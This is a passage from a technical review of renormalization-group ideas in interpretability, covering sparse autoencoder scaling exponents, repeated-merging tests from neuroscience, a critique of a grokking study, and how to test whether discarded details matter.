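Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies to real SAEs. In their experiments with hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, b was only about 0.05, whereas the formula n^(−2/d) gives at least 0.25. One likely reason is that their loss includes the sparsity penalty, which remains however finely the SAE covers the sphere. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving after about two dictionary features per dimension. Real features vary in strength, so the researchers consider this the strongest argument against the runaway case.

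Their estimate of *a* is less convincing. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection for Gemma 2, firing frequency fell with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. They take this to suggest that *a* is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is 1 + *a*, so these measurements would make *a* negative.

They also looked for nearly parallel features, which should appear if a dictionary covers a curve finely. Some Gemma Scope dictionaries had between 10 and 100 features whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they investigated, all of those neighbours had stopped firing, so they weren't covering anything. This is evidence against dense coverage of circles, but weaker evidence about high-dimensional surfaces, where even many directions can be far apart.

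### Why training favours splitting

The capacity model assumes the best allocation of features but does not describe how training would reach it. Dalili and Mahdavi study the training objective of SAEs that penalise the sum of the activations. They prove that a compact set of perpendicular directions is not a minimum of this objective, even if it spans a multi-dimensional feature exactly.

A two-dimensional example shows why, using an activation of length 1 halfway between two perpendicular features. Reconstructing it fully takes about 0.71 of each feature, a total of 1.41, while a single diagonal feature needs only 1. The penalty also reduces every active feature slightly below its ideal value, so two active features leave a larger error than one. If the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the feature values, with λ = 0.1, adding the diagonal feature reduces the loss at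 this point from 0.131 to 0.095.

The proof shows that an unused feature can rotate gradually towards the diagonal, with the loss staying level at first and then falling. The same argument applies to the gaps between the new directions until the directions are about λ/t apart, where t is the length of the activations. Covering a D-dimensional feature at that spacing takes (t/λ)^(D − 1) directions, up to a constant factor. If t is ten times λ, that is on the order of 10 directions in two dimensions and 1,000 in four. Covering the feature more finely no longer reduces the loss, so the sparsity penalty acts as a cutoff.

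The proof concerns one feature whose activations all have the same length, and it assumes the best possible feature values for every input. The SAEs of Michaud and colleagues may have stopped splitting when the length varied because they didn't meet these assumptions. A threshold that makes an SAE feature fire only on a narrow arc of one circle makes it fire on a wider arc of a larger circle, so the feature can't be equally specific at every length.

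Dalili and Mahdavi propose replacing single directions with small blocks of directions. Their subspace-aware SAE, SASA, keeps the blocks with the largest total activation on each input, without counting the directions within a block separately. A penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than necessary. They prove that the best solution for one feature of fixed length puts the whole feature in one block, provided the penalty is suitable and the blocks are at least as large as the feature's dimension.

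On GPT-2, the average absorption rate fell from 37.2 per cent with an existing SAE to 6.6 per cent with SASA, which used half as many training tokens. On Mistral-7B it fell from 24.0 to 18.3 per cent. A better-matched comparison on one GPT-2 layer gave all the SAEs the same training data:

| SAE | Absorption | Variance explained | Automated interpretability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.267 | 1.000 | 0.710 |
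| TopK | 0.114 | 0.993 | 0.831 |
| SASA | 0.046 | 0.989 | 0.833 |

Grouping directions into blocks more than halved absorption compared with a TopK SAE, with slightly worse reconstruction and about the same interpretability. Researchers must still choose the number and size of the blocks, but a block of two directions reconstructs a circle exactly, so the circle no longer has a scaling exponent.

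### Exponents in 68 layers

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of SAE exponents, tests whether they depend on the shape of the activations. It analyses 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. With 50 active features, the exponent fitted for each layer was low in the middle layers and peaked about five-sixths of the way through each model, at a value within about 0.03 of the 0.181 found in GPT-4.

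They also measured the shape of each layer's activations, using separate text and no SAE. They estimated the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring activations. To measure curvature, they fitted a flat sheet to the 30 nearest neighbours of each activation and another to the nearest 200. If the wider neighbourhood had a larger share of its variation outside the sheet, the surface was curved. Finally, they measured how much the sheet tilted between nearby points and how much the dimension varied within a neighbourhood.

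Layers with higher intrinsic dimension and curvature had smaller exponents. Curvature alone explained 98 per cent of the variance in exponents between layers of the 2B model and 93 per cent in the 9B model, compared with 88 and 81 per cent for intrinsic dimension.

Since both shape and exponents change gradually through a network, a layer's position might predict its exponent as well as shape does. To test this, Zaher and colleagues divided each model into four runs of consecutive layers and predicted the exponents in each run from the other runs, leaving out the layers next to it. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

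| Predictor | 2B, fitted | 2B, held out | 9B, fitted | 9B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Cubic spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The depth curves fitted the known layers well but failed on the missing ones. They were a fairly weak baseline, since polynomials often extrapolate badly. After the researchers removed the part of the exponent that depth could explain, shape did not predict the remainder in held-out layers either. Transfer between the models is stronger evidence. A formula fitted to curvature in the 2B model explained 92 per cent of the variance in the 9B model, and one fitted to the 9B model explained 97 per cent in the 2B model. Both models belong to the same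 family, though, so this doesn't show that the formula would work for others.

### Separating dimension from curvature

Dimension and curvature rise and fall together in Gemma, so Zaher and colleagues created 150 artificial surfaces on which they could vary the two independently. The surfaces had 4 to 16 dimensions, lay in a 128-dimensional space and ranged from exactly flat to strongly curved. They trained TopK SAEs on each surface with 32 active features and dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096, using the same stopping rule for every size.

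The main analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. If a surface has fewer dimensions, 32 active features can represent both its flat directions and the main directions in which it bends.

| Quantity | Explained by dimension alone | Explained by curvature alone | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which error falls | 82% | 9% | 90% |
| Error of the largest dictionary | 23% | 51% | 76% |

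Dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat surfaces almost perfectly.

This seems to conflict with the Gemma results, where curvature was the better predictor of the exponent. The explanation is the floor. Most Gemma layers have SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor, so the researchers fitted a power law without one. Suppose that making the dictionary four times as large halves the removable error from 0.20 to 0.10, which is a true exponent of 0.5:

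| Floor | Error, small dictionary | Error, large dictionary | Exponent fitted without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

A higher floor makes the same rate look slower when the fit omits it. Three layers of the 2B model had enough SAE sizes to fit with and without a floor. Their exponents fell from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rose in the fits without a floor, but stayed between 0.38 and 0.40 when a floor was included. Of the three layers tested in the 9B model, the one with the highest intrinsic dimension had the lowest exponent after allowing for a floor. Much of the apparent variation between layers may come from differences in their floors, but six layers are too few to settle this.

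Zaher and colleagues call the remaining error a geometric wall. They argue that a sparse combination of directions is flat, so it misses part of a curved surface even when the dictionary is unlimited. The circle is a counterexample. With only one direction active, its error is sin²(π/n), which approaches zero as the number of directions n grows. In their conclusion, they claim only that larger dictionaries reduce this error slowly over the sizes that people can train, and they leave the unlimited case open.

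Uneven training may also affect the exponents. The dictionaries of 65,000 and 128,000 features received twice as many training tokens as those of 16,000. They would have needed about 2.5 and 3.9 times as many to converge equally well, according to the rule Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. In the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger dictionary even had a higher error than the smaller one at 50 active features. The experiment with artificial surfaces avoided this problem by training every size under the same rule.

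### A property of the activations or of the SAE?

The variation between layers rules out a scaling law with one exponent for this collection of SAEs. Layers with the same shape could still have the same exponent, which would be a weaker kind of universality. The transfer between the two Gemma models supports this, as does the success of predictors measured without an SAE. Gao and colleagues, whom Zaher and colleagues cite, also found that the exponent differs greatly between kinds of data. It was about 0.26 for GPT-2 Small activations and 0.04 for 768-dimensional random noise.

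The exponent also depends on the SAE. It changes if we vary the number of active features or replace TopK with ReLU, and a block dictionary can remove a circle's exponent altogether. The exponent is therefore best regarded as a joint property of the activations and the method used to describe them.

We can't simply read a dimension from a Gemma exponent, because the formula n^(−2/d) assumes one active direction and these SAEs had 50. The six layers where the researchers could fit a floor have estimated intrinsic dimensions d of about 15 to 26, for which the formula gives exponents of 0.08 to 0.13. The fitted exponents of 0.38 to 0.40 in the 2B model would imply a dimension of only about 5.

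A useful next experiment would be to train ReLU, TopK and block dictionaries on the same layers, at several sizes and to equal convergence. The exponents might differ between dictionary types but still rank the layers in the same order. The ranking would then be a property of the activations, although this would be a weaker result than in physics, where different systems share the same numerical exponents.

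### A renormalization theory of learning curves

Physicists have worked out a fuller renormalization theory for a different exponent, the rate at which a network's error falls as it receives more training examples. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, use eigenvalue order in a kernel as their scale. They start from an extremely wide network trained on P examples, which learns a fraction

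λᵢ / (λᵢ + κ/P)

of the i-th pattern in its target. Here λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue and κ is a constant that sets the noise in training. The network learns patterns whose eigenvalues are well above κ/P and misses those well below it.

Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^−u and the squared sizes of the patterns in the target fall as i^−v. The number of learned patterns then grows as P^(1/u), where P is the number of examples. For moderate values of v greater than 1, the remaining error falls as P^(−(v − 1)/u). If u and v are both 2, four times as many examples double the number of learned patterns and halve the error.

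Coarse-graining the network removes the patterns with the smallest eigenvalues, then rescales the pattern numbers so that the cutoff returns to its original value. The pattern number thus serves as a unit of length, which neurons and SAE features lack.

Adding a weak interaction between patterns to the theory can represent the effect of finite width or a change in the loss function. An interaction in a magnet usually has one scaling exponent near a fixed point. In this theory, the interaction connects patterns at every scale, and the patterns are discrete, so different parts of the calculation grow at different rates. Peraza Coppola and colleagues therefore give the interaction a range of exponents, called a scaling interval. For one set of parameters in their paper, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so halving the cutoff multiplies the interaction's effect by between 2.6 and 5.3. The interaction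 is relevant because the whole interval is positive. The rule for updating the interaction also depends on the scale already reached, so the theory has no conventional fixed point at a nonzero interaction strength.

The claim of universality applies to large datasets. With more examples, the network learns more patterns, so coarse-graining removes fewer unlearned patterns before it reaches the learned ones, and the interaction grows less. Two networks that behave differently on small datasets because of their interactions therefore become more alike on large ones, and both approach the network without interactions. Their exponents can still differ, because the exponent depends on u and v. The theory assumes that networks are close to the extremely wide limit, where they learn few new features.

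Gao and colleagues found that, with 128 active features, TopK's advantage over ReLU increased with dictionary size. This is evidence against the corresponding claim for SAEs, which would be that the type of SAE matters less as the dictionary grows and the shape of the activations determines the rate.

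## Testing for scale invariance by repeated merging

An exponent fitted to reconstruction error describes how well a dictionary covers the activations. It doesn't test for a fixed point, where coarse-graining would leave the interactions unchanged. Physicists who study the brain have a procedure, now called phenomenological renormalization, that comes closer to such a test and doesn't require knowing which units are near each other. *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons* (Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for recordings from mice.

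### The procedure

In a magnet, neighbouring atoms are also the most strongly correlated ones. Neurons connect over long distances, so Meshulam and colleagues let correlation take the place of nearness:

1. Record the activity of N units at many moments and compute the correlation between every pair.
2. Add the activities of the most correlated pair to make one new variable, and set that pair aside.
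3. Do the same with the most correlated pair among the units that remain, until every unit has a partner.
4. Recompute the correlations among the N/2 new variables and start again.

After k rounds, each variable is the summed activity of a cluster of K = 2^k units. (K is a cluster size here, not a coupling.)

The researchers cannot estimate all the interactions at each round of merging from a finite recording, so they track simpler statistics and look for the regularities that a fixed point would produce.

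If two units each have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their summed activity is 2v(1 + ρ). Independent units have ρ = 0, so each round of merging doubles the variance, and it grows as K. Perfectly correlated units have ρ = 1, so each round quadruples the variance, and it grows as K². An exponent between 1 and 2 means that partners remain partly correlated however large the clusters become. For example, the variance grows as K^1.4 if partners have a correlation of 0.32 in every round.

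The probability of silence is the fraction of moments at which no unit in a cluster is active. For independent units, the probabilities that each unit is silent multiply, so the negative logarithm of the probability of silence grows in proportion to the number of units, K. In a model of the same form as the Ising model, the probability of silence is 1/Z, where Z is the partition function, so its logarithm corresponds to a free energy.

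The covariance spectrum comes from the original units inside each cluster. At a fixed point, the r-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix for a cluster of K units should be proportional to (K/r)^μ. The eigenvalues for clusters of 32 and 128 units should then fall on the same curve as a function of r/K.

The correlation time is how long a cluster's activity takes to stop resembling its earlier values. It should grow as a power of K, because large groups usually fluctuate more slowly than small ones.

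Meshulam and colleagues also examine the whole distribution of a cluster's activity. Adding up many weakly correlated variables produces a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, which keeps its shape through further rounds of merging. This is also a fixed point, but a trivial one. It would be interesting if the distribution settled into a different shape.

### What it found in brains

The recordings were made in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation, while a mouse ran along a virtual track. In the first mouse, a microscope recorded 1,485 cells for 40 minutes. *Coarse-graining and hints of scaling in a population of 1000+ neurons* (2018), a longer account by Meshulam and colleagues, repeats the analysis in three mice. *Unveiling the intrinsic dynamics of biological and artificial neural networks* (Morales, di Santo and Muñoz, 2023) reviews its application to electrode recordings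 from 16 regions of the mouse brain. The table gives the exponents.

| Quantity | Independent units | Hippocampus, three mice | Average of 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 1 | 1.40, 1.56, 1.73 | 1.38 |
| Negative log of silence probability | 1 | 0.88, 0.89, 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Covariance eigenvalues (μ) | 0, if equally variable | 0.71, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Correlation time | 0 | 0.16, 0.17, 0.34 | 0.22 |

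A silence exponent slightly below 1 makes it much more likely that all the cells in a large group are silent at once. If each cell is silent 97 per cent of the time, 256 independent cells would all be silent in 0.04 per cent of moments. With an exponent of 0.87, the figure is 2.3 per cent. The silence exponent agreed between mice within its small error bars, but the variance exponent differed between mice by about twice as much as the measurement errors would explain.

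The correlation time is weaker evidence. With an exponent of 0.16, clusters of 256 cells have a correlation time only about 2.4 times that of single cells, and many curves look like a power law over so short a range.

Meshulam and colleagues regard the shape of the activity distribution as further evidence. As clusters grew, the distribution changed little and approached an exponential rather than a Gaussian. They also coarse-grained the data by keeping only the directions of largest variance, and the distribution was still not Gaussian when they kept fewer than 1 per cent of the directions.

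Searching for the strongest correlations could itself create a pattern, since some pairs correlate by chance. To check this, Meshulam and colleagues shifted each cell's recording by a different random interval, which preserves the timing within each cell's activity but breaks its correlations with other cells. The variance exponent fell to about 1, the silence exponent rose to 1, and the activity distribution quickly became Gaussian. *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* (2025) instead paired neurons at random in the original recordings, and also found exponents of about 1 for both variance and silence. The nontrivial exponents therefore depend on the merging rule as well as the neurons, just as whether a magnet has a fixed point depends on how one coarse-grains it.

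### What it found in artificial networks

The artificial networks in these studies are simulations with random connections, not trained language models. Meshulam and colleagues simulated 1,485 units that drive one another through a nonlinear function, with connections strong enough to keep the network active without any input. They found no scaling. A line fitted to the variance had a slope of 1.54, with an error of 0.48, and the points curved systematically away from it. The eigenvalue curves for different cluster sizes did not coincide, and the activity distribution became Gaussian. A fitted exponent is therefore not enough to show scaling, because a line can be fitted even to points that curve, and this slope was within the range found in mice.

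Morales and colleagues applied the procedure to a network of 1,024 units that respond linearly to one another and to random noise. The parameter g sets the strength of the connections, and the network becomes unstable at g = 1. When g was 0.2 or 0.6, the variance exponent was about 1, as it is for independent units. When g was 0.95, the exponent was 1.38, the same as the average for the brain regions. The exponents for correlation time and eigenvalues were also close to the brain's.

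This suggests that the procedure can detect a network near a critical point, but the numerical match is less impressive than it looks. There are no results for values of g between 0.6 and 0.95, so the exponent of 1.38 might be specific to g = 0.95 rather than to the critical point. The model also can't reproduce the distribution found in the hippocampus, because a linear network driven by Gaussian noise has Gaussian activity at every cluster size and is never exactly silent. It matches three of the brain's exponents but lacks the non-Gaussian distribution that Meshulam and colleagues consider a sign of a nontrivial fixed point.

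Morales and colleagues also studied an echo state network, in which only the output weights are trained. It classified images of handwritten digits best when its internal dynamics were close to instability. They didn't apply repeated merging to this network, so the result doesn't test the procedure further.

### Hidden common inputs

The main objection is that units can show the same scaling without interacting. In *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal criticality in large biological systems*, Morrell, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) simulated neurons that respond to a few shared, changing signals. The model has no critical point, but for suitable settings it produces power laws, and the researchers compare their exponents directly with those from the hippocampus.

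A single shared signal is usually too simple to do this. Suppose that every unit has variance 1 and that every pair has a correlation of 0.05 because of one common input. The variance of a cluster is then

K + 0.05 K(K − 1).

The variance grows roughly as K for small clusters, where the first term dominates, and roughly as K² for large ones, where the second does. The exponent rises from 1.07 between 1 and 2 units to 1.54 between 16 and 32 and 1.90 between 128 and 256, so the logarithmic plot is clearly curved. Several inputs that affect different groups of units can bend the plot at different cluster sizes, and together the bends may approximate a straight line. This would fit the simulations of Morrell and colleagues, in which scaling required at least five hidden inputs. Weak inputs also spoiled the scaling of the variance.

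To test this objection, one can simulate units that share the suspected input but are otherwise independent, and then merge them in the same way. Meshulam and colleagues did this for the mouse's position on the track. About half of the cells they recorded were place cells, which fire only when the animal is in a particular place. The researchers estimated each cell's probability of firing at each position, then used these probabilities to simulate each cell independently along the mouse's actual path.

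These simulated cells did not scale properly. The fitted variance exponent was 1.78, but the points fell below the line for small clusters and above it for large ones. The curve crossed the line at about 18 cells, roughly the number whose centres fit within the width of one place field, so the merging procedure had detected the characteristic size of the shared input.

This is good evidence that position alone doesn't explain the scaling, but it can't rule out inputs that nobody measured. The review *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) rejects the suggestion that models with hidden inputs generally produce scaling. It adds that if hidden inputs are the explanation, it is unclear why the exponents should agree between animals. The parameter sweeps of Morrell and colleagues support the first point, since many settings failed to produce scaling. But hidden inputs could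 still explain the scaling even if only some models with them produce it, and *Place-cell heterogeneity underlies power-laws in hippocampal activity* now attributes the power laws to differences among the place cells themselves.

The review also describes simulations of the contact process, in which active units switch on their neighbours and then switch off at random. The variance had a slightly nontrivial exponent even away from the critical point, so an exponent between 1 and 2 is a reason to look further but does not prove that there is a fixed point.

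### Block merging and grokking

*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, the grokking study that merges 500 neurons into 250 blocks, applies a related method to a trained network. It merges neurons only once and tracks interactions directly instead of variances. The network learns addition modulo 97, and the study focuses on epoch 145, when the network's accuracy on unseen examples rises fastest.

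The study defines the coupling between two neurons by how the training loss responds when both change in size, where size is measured by squared weights. It then arranges the neurons in a line so that strongly coupled ones tend to be close together. The average coupling of the nearest pairs is 2.1 times that of the farthest, a difference that is absent when the order is random. The study summarises the couplings, both before and after merging, by their average over immediate neighbours and their average over second neighbours.

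The study measures these averages before and after merging, at 13 points in training and 5 settings of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which gives 65 pairs of values. It fits a linear rule to these pairs and finds eigenvalues of 1.57 and −1.62. Both have an absolute value greater than 1, so the study concludes that there are two relevant directions. It then derives five critical exponents from the eigenvalues, which differ by 1 to 10 per cent from estimates made without merging.

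However, the fit weights the 65 pairs very unequally. The central pair has a weight of 1, its neighbours in training time 0.21 and its neighbours in weight decay 0.05. These five pairs carry about 97 per cent of the total weight. By a standard formula, the 65 pairs are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted ones, fewer than the minimum of three needed to determine a linear rule of this kind. The study gives no error bars for the rule. It uses the random order only to check how coupling changes with distance, not to find what eigenvalues a random order would give.

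The eigenvalues also depend on a choice of units. The study assigns each block the average size of its two neurons. Raising a block's value by 1 therefore raises both neurons by 1, so the coupling between two blocks is the sum of four neuron couplings. If a block's value were the sum of its neurons, as in the procedure of Meshulam and colleagues, raising it by 1 would raise each neuron by one half. Every merged coupling would be a quarter as large, the eigenvalues would be 0.39 and −0.40, and both directions would be irrelevant. The predicted exponent for the correlation length would change from 1.44 to −0.76, which makes no physical sense.

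In physics, requiring a fixed point to exist helps settle such choices, but the study does not locate one. Almost any linear rule with a constant term has a fixed point, so the study would need to show that this point lies near the couplings measured at epoch 145. The negative eigenvalue is also a problem because it means that a disturbance reverses direction at each merging. If merging steps compose smoothly, growth factors are powers of the change in length and can't be negative. The study attributes the sign to its use of only two averages and takes the absolute value.

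The best support for the study's exponents comes from 350 further training runs with seven different moduli. The transition became sharper as the modulus grew, with an exponent of 1.40 compared with the predicted 1.44. But this test treats the modulus as the system's size, whereas merging changes the number of neurons, so the study has to assume that the two are equivalent.

The analysis is therefore a local fit to one merging step and doesn't establish a fixed point. Continuing the merging to 125 and then 62 blocks would provide stronger evidence. Near a fixed point, the couplings at the centre would stay the same after suitable rescaling, and each step would give the same eigenvalues.

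### A test for SAE features

A limited search found no study that applies repeated merging to SAE features or language model activations. The procedure would suit SAE features because they are zero on most tokens, just as biological neurons are silent most of the time. Tokens would replace moments in time, and a dictionary of 16,384 features would still leave 64 clusters after eight rounds of merging.

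Chance correlations would be a serious problem, because two rare features that each fire once in the sample, on the same token, have a correlation of 1. One could avoid most of these errors by choosing the pairs on one half of the text and measuring the exponents on the other. The shifted and random-pair controls should also give variance exponents close to 1.

The result would also depend on the span of text used to measure correlation. Merging features by their correlation on single tokens would not recover the weekday feature, since the Monday and Tuesday features never fire together, but they might well correlate over spans of a hundred tokens. Morales and colleagues warn that correlations between neurons can depend drastically on the length of the time bins, so an experiment with SAEs should compare several spans.

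TopK SAEs would need particular care because the SAE, rather than the network, would cause part of the result. If exactly 50 features fire on every token, the number active in the whole dictionary never varies, so the variance of the number active in a cluster must eventually fall to zero as clusters grow to include every feature.

Common inputs are an even greater concern here than in the brain. The encoder computes all of a layer's features from the same activation vector, and the features do not act on one another within the layer. Their correlations therefore come from this shared input, apart from any caused by competition for places in a TopK SAE. Scaling in these correlations would reflect how the network represents a body of text, and would not be evidence of a critical point in the interactions between features.

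One control is to estimate how often each feature fires for a given token and topic, then simulate features that fire independently at those rates. If the simulated features scaled the same way, token and topic would be enough to explain the scaling. Repeating the procedure on an untrained network with the same text would show how much of the scaling depends on training.

In a scale-invariant system, the correlation between merged partners would stay roughly constant from round to round. It would drift towards 0 if the clusters were becoming independent, with the variance exponent approaching 1, and towards 1 if a single shared signal were coming to dominate. Either drift would count against scale invariance, as would a bend in the variance at a particular cluster size, like the one at 18 place cells, or eigenvalue curves that did not coincide.

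Finally, one could run the test on dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 features for the same layer. If the larger dictionary only describes the same structure more finely, its clusters of four features should behave much like single features in the smaller one, and both dictionaries should give the same exponents. Different exponents would mean that the apparent scaling depends on dictionary size.

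## Deciding what can be discarded, and where the analogy fails

A coarse description can follow a clean scaling law and still mislead, because a detail it leaves out may change the result. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want a guarantee that the discarded details don't affect the result, which they call separation of scales. They treat it as the core safety-relevant property of any renormalization scheme for networks.

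### Stating the bound

Split an activation into a coarse part c, which the description keeps, and a discarded part r, which includes the error term. Then choose a measurement X, such as the logit for a digit. Separation of scales holds with tolerance ε if

|X(c, r) − X(c, r′)| ≤ ε

for every coarse part c and every pair of discarded parts r and r′ within a stated range. The range is necessary because a large enough push in almost any direction will change a network's output.

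The Ising chain has a property that helps physicists prove such bounds. If K is 1 and both neighbours of a spin are +1, the spin itself is +1 with probability 0.98, regardless of the other spins in the chain. A removed spin can therefore affect distant spins only through the neighbours that remain. Greenspan and colleagues want networks to have an approximate version of this property, which they call hierarchical conditional independence. Physicists can prove separation of scales for many idealised theories and rely on evidence such as scaling laws for some others. In the agenda, rigorous results for networks are expected in toy models first.

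### Testing by perturbation

The agenda proposes perturbing the supposedly irrelevant directions to see how much the measurement changes. With a dictionary, one would hold the kept features fixed, alter the discarded features and the error term, run the later layers, and record the largest change in X.

Overlapping features make it hard to hold the coarse part fixed. In the SAE that Chanin and colleagues studied, the "short" feature supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general feature did. Altering "short" as a fine detail would therefore also alter the coarse information. A linear probe for the coarse property, applied after each perturbation, would detect this change.

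If features are tested one at a time, which ones can be discarded depends on the dictionary's size. Suppose a researcher discards every feature that cannot change any logit by more than 0.01. A feature with an effect of 0.04 stays. If a larger dictionary splits it into five equal parts that fire together, each has an effect of 0.008 and the researcher discards all five. The test must therefore perturb the discarded features together. If sparsity allows at most 50 discarded features to be active at once and their effects add, their total effect on a logit is at most 0.5, whatever the dictionary's size.

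Testing with random perturbations measures their typical effect, which can be far smaller than the worst case. Suppose a logit responds linearly to 400 perpendicular discarded directions, and every perturbation has the same length. A random perturbation typically has 1/√400, or 1/20, of the largest possible effect. Even the largest effect among a thousand random perturbations would usually be only about a sixth of that maximum.

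A researcher can instead search for the most damaging perturbation, for example by following the gradient of X. In a nonlinear network the search may miss it, so a failed search is evidence, but not proof, that no perturbation does serious damage. Proof requires a mathematical upper limit on a perturbation's effect, and simple limits are often too loose to use. For example, if each of 20 layers could at most double a perturbation, multiplying the layers' limits would give an overall limit of about a million times its original size.

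Greenspan and colleagues would prefer a strict bound that covers every discarded component, but they think a probabilistic statement is achievable, namely that the discarded components are unlikely to have more than a small influence given the coarse description. The difference matters if the inputs change, because a combination that was rare in the test data may become common.

### A feature that fires once in a million tokens

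Compare two features that raise the logit of the same token. The model gives that token a probability of 0.1 per cent when neither feature is present.

| | Common feature | Rare feature |
|---|---|---|
| How often it fires | 1 token in 10 | 1 token in 1,000,000 |
| Amount it adds to the logit | 0.1 | 10 |
| Mean attribution over all tokens | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Token's probability when it fires | 0.11% | 96% |

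By mean attribution, the common feature is a thousand times more important than the rare one, even though the common feature hardly affects any prediction and the rare one determines the output whenever it fires.

The rare feature would have about a 90 per cent chance of never firing in an evaluation on 100,000 randomly chosen tokens. Deleting it would then leave the results unchanged, so the deletion would pass the test. But the feature would fire about a thousand times in a system that processes a billion tokens.

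A better test is to switch the feature on where it is normally off, at the highest activation considered possible. This may be too strict, since the feature might never occur in those contexts. Limiting the test to activations that real inputs can produce would be fairer, but nobody can list all of those inputs. How much the guarantee covers therefore depends on the stated range of r. A feature this rare may also be missing from the dictionary. Its effect would then be in the error term, and a test of only the listed features would miss it.

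### Dangerously irrelevant couplings

Physicists have a related problem with couplings that shrink under coarse-graining but still affect the large-scale result. Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, explain it for magnets in more than four dimensions. In a simple approximation, a magnet's free energy is

½ t m² + ¼ u m⁴,

where m is the magnetisation, t is the temperature measured from the critical point, and u is a positive coupling. Below the critical temperature t is negative, and the free energy is lowest at

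m = √(−t/u).

In five dimensions, each doubling of the length scale multiplies t by 4 and halves u, so u is irrelevant in the technical sense. But u still can't be set to zero, because the formula for m divides by the square root of u, and m grows without limit as u approaches zero.

This also changes a scaling exponent. We start with u = 1 and coarse-grain until t reaches −1. The change in units at each doubling multiplies the magnetisation by √8, so we divide out these factors at the end to recover the original value.

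| Starting t | Doublings | Final u | Magnetisation in new units | Original magnetisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/16 | 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2/8 = 1/4 |
| −1/256 | 4 | 1/16 | 4 | 4/64 = 1/16 |

Moving 16 times closer to the critical point divides the magnetisation by 4, so the exponent is ½. Someone who ignored u would assume the magnetisation in the new units was the same in both rows, and would conclude that the magnetisation in the original units falls by a factor of 8, which gives an exponent of ¾.

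*Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations* defines a dangerous irrelevant variable as an irrelevant variable that makes the free energy, or one of its low-order derivatives, diverge. Michael Fisher introduced the idea and wrote that such variables, though uncommon, are "not truly exceptional". His correction kept the renormalization framework and fixed the exponents for infinitely large systems, but the theory still gave wrong predictions for finite ones. For example, in simulations of a five-dimensional Ising model of width L, the response to a magnetic field at the critical point grew as L^2.5, but the corrected theory predicted L². Berche and colleagues describe later work that extended Fisher's idea to correlations to resolve this discrepancy.

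Greenspan and colleagues propose a counterpart in networks, a dangerously irrelevant feature that shrinks under coarse-graining but whose fluctuations still have a definite effect on large-scale behaviour. They give no example from a trained network. The one-in-a-million feature is similar, but it is dangerous because averaging hides its large effect, whereas u in the magnet does become small and is dangerous because of division by it.

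A closer match could arise where a network divides an activation vector by its length, as many do between layers. If the coarse part cancels to zero, a discarded part of length 0.01 is scaled up to length 1 and becomes the next layer's entire input. A test that perturbed only typical activations would probably miss this case.

### Evidence from small singular values

Researchers have tested one common rule for discarding detail, removing the weakest directions of a weight matrix. The singular value decomposition describes a matrix using a set of perpendicular input directions. The matrix turns each one into an output direction and multiplies it by a number called its singular value. An input along a direction with singular value 0.1 comes out at a tenth of its original size.

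Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, divided the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model into ten equal groups by size. They set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type and measured how much the model's predictions worsened on a collection of books. Removing the largest tenth always did considerable damage. In the matrices that compute attention patterns, removing groups of smaller values did less damage. But in the two matrices of each MLP, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

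These small singular values also differ from those of a large random matrix, which fall within a known range. Training had pushed some MLP values below that range and others above it, and the corresponding input directions lined up with eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix. In one matrix of BERT, an older language model, the best match had a cosine similarity above 0.5, whereas random directions in its 768-dimensional space would give roughly 0.1. In Pythia's MLPs, the match for the smallest values appeared only late in training.

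The Pythia experiment shows that the size of a singular value is an unsafe guide to what one can remove from a weight matrix. Because the experiment measures average prediction quality, it can show that a rule for choosing what to remove is bad, but it could not establish that a rule is good. It is also not quite evidence that low-variance activations matter, because a singular value measures how strongly a matrix scales inputs along a direction, not how much the activations vary along it. In the comparison with the covariance matrix, a match with any eigenvector also counts, whether its variance is large or small.

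In a second experiment, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth of singular values before fine-tuning kept accuracy within the variation between training runs, but removing them afterward reduced it sharply. They conclude that fine-tuning works mainly through the directions with small singular values, and warn that pruning an aligned model could remove its alignment.

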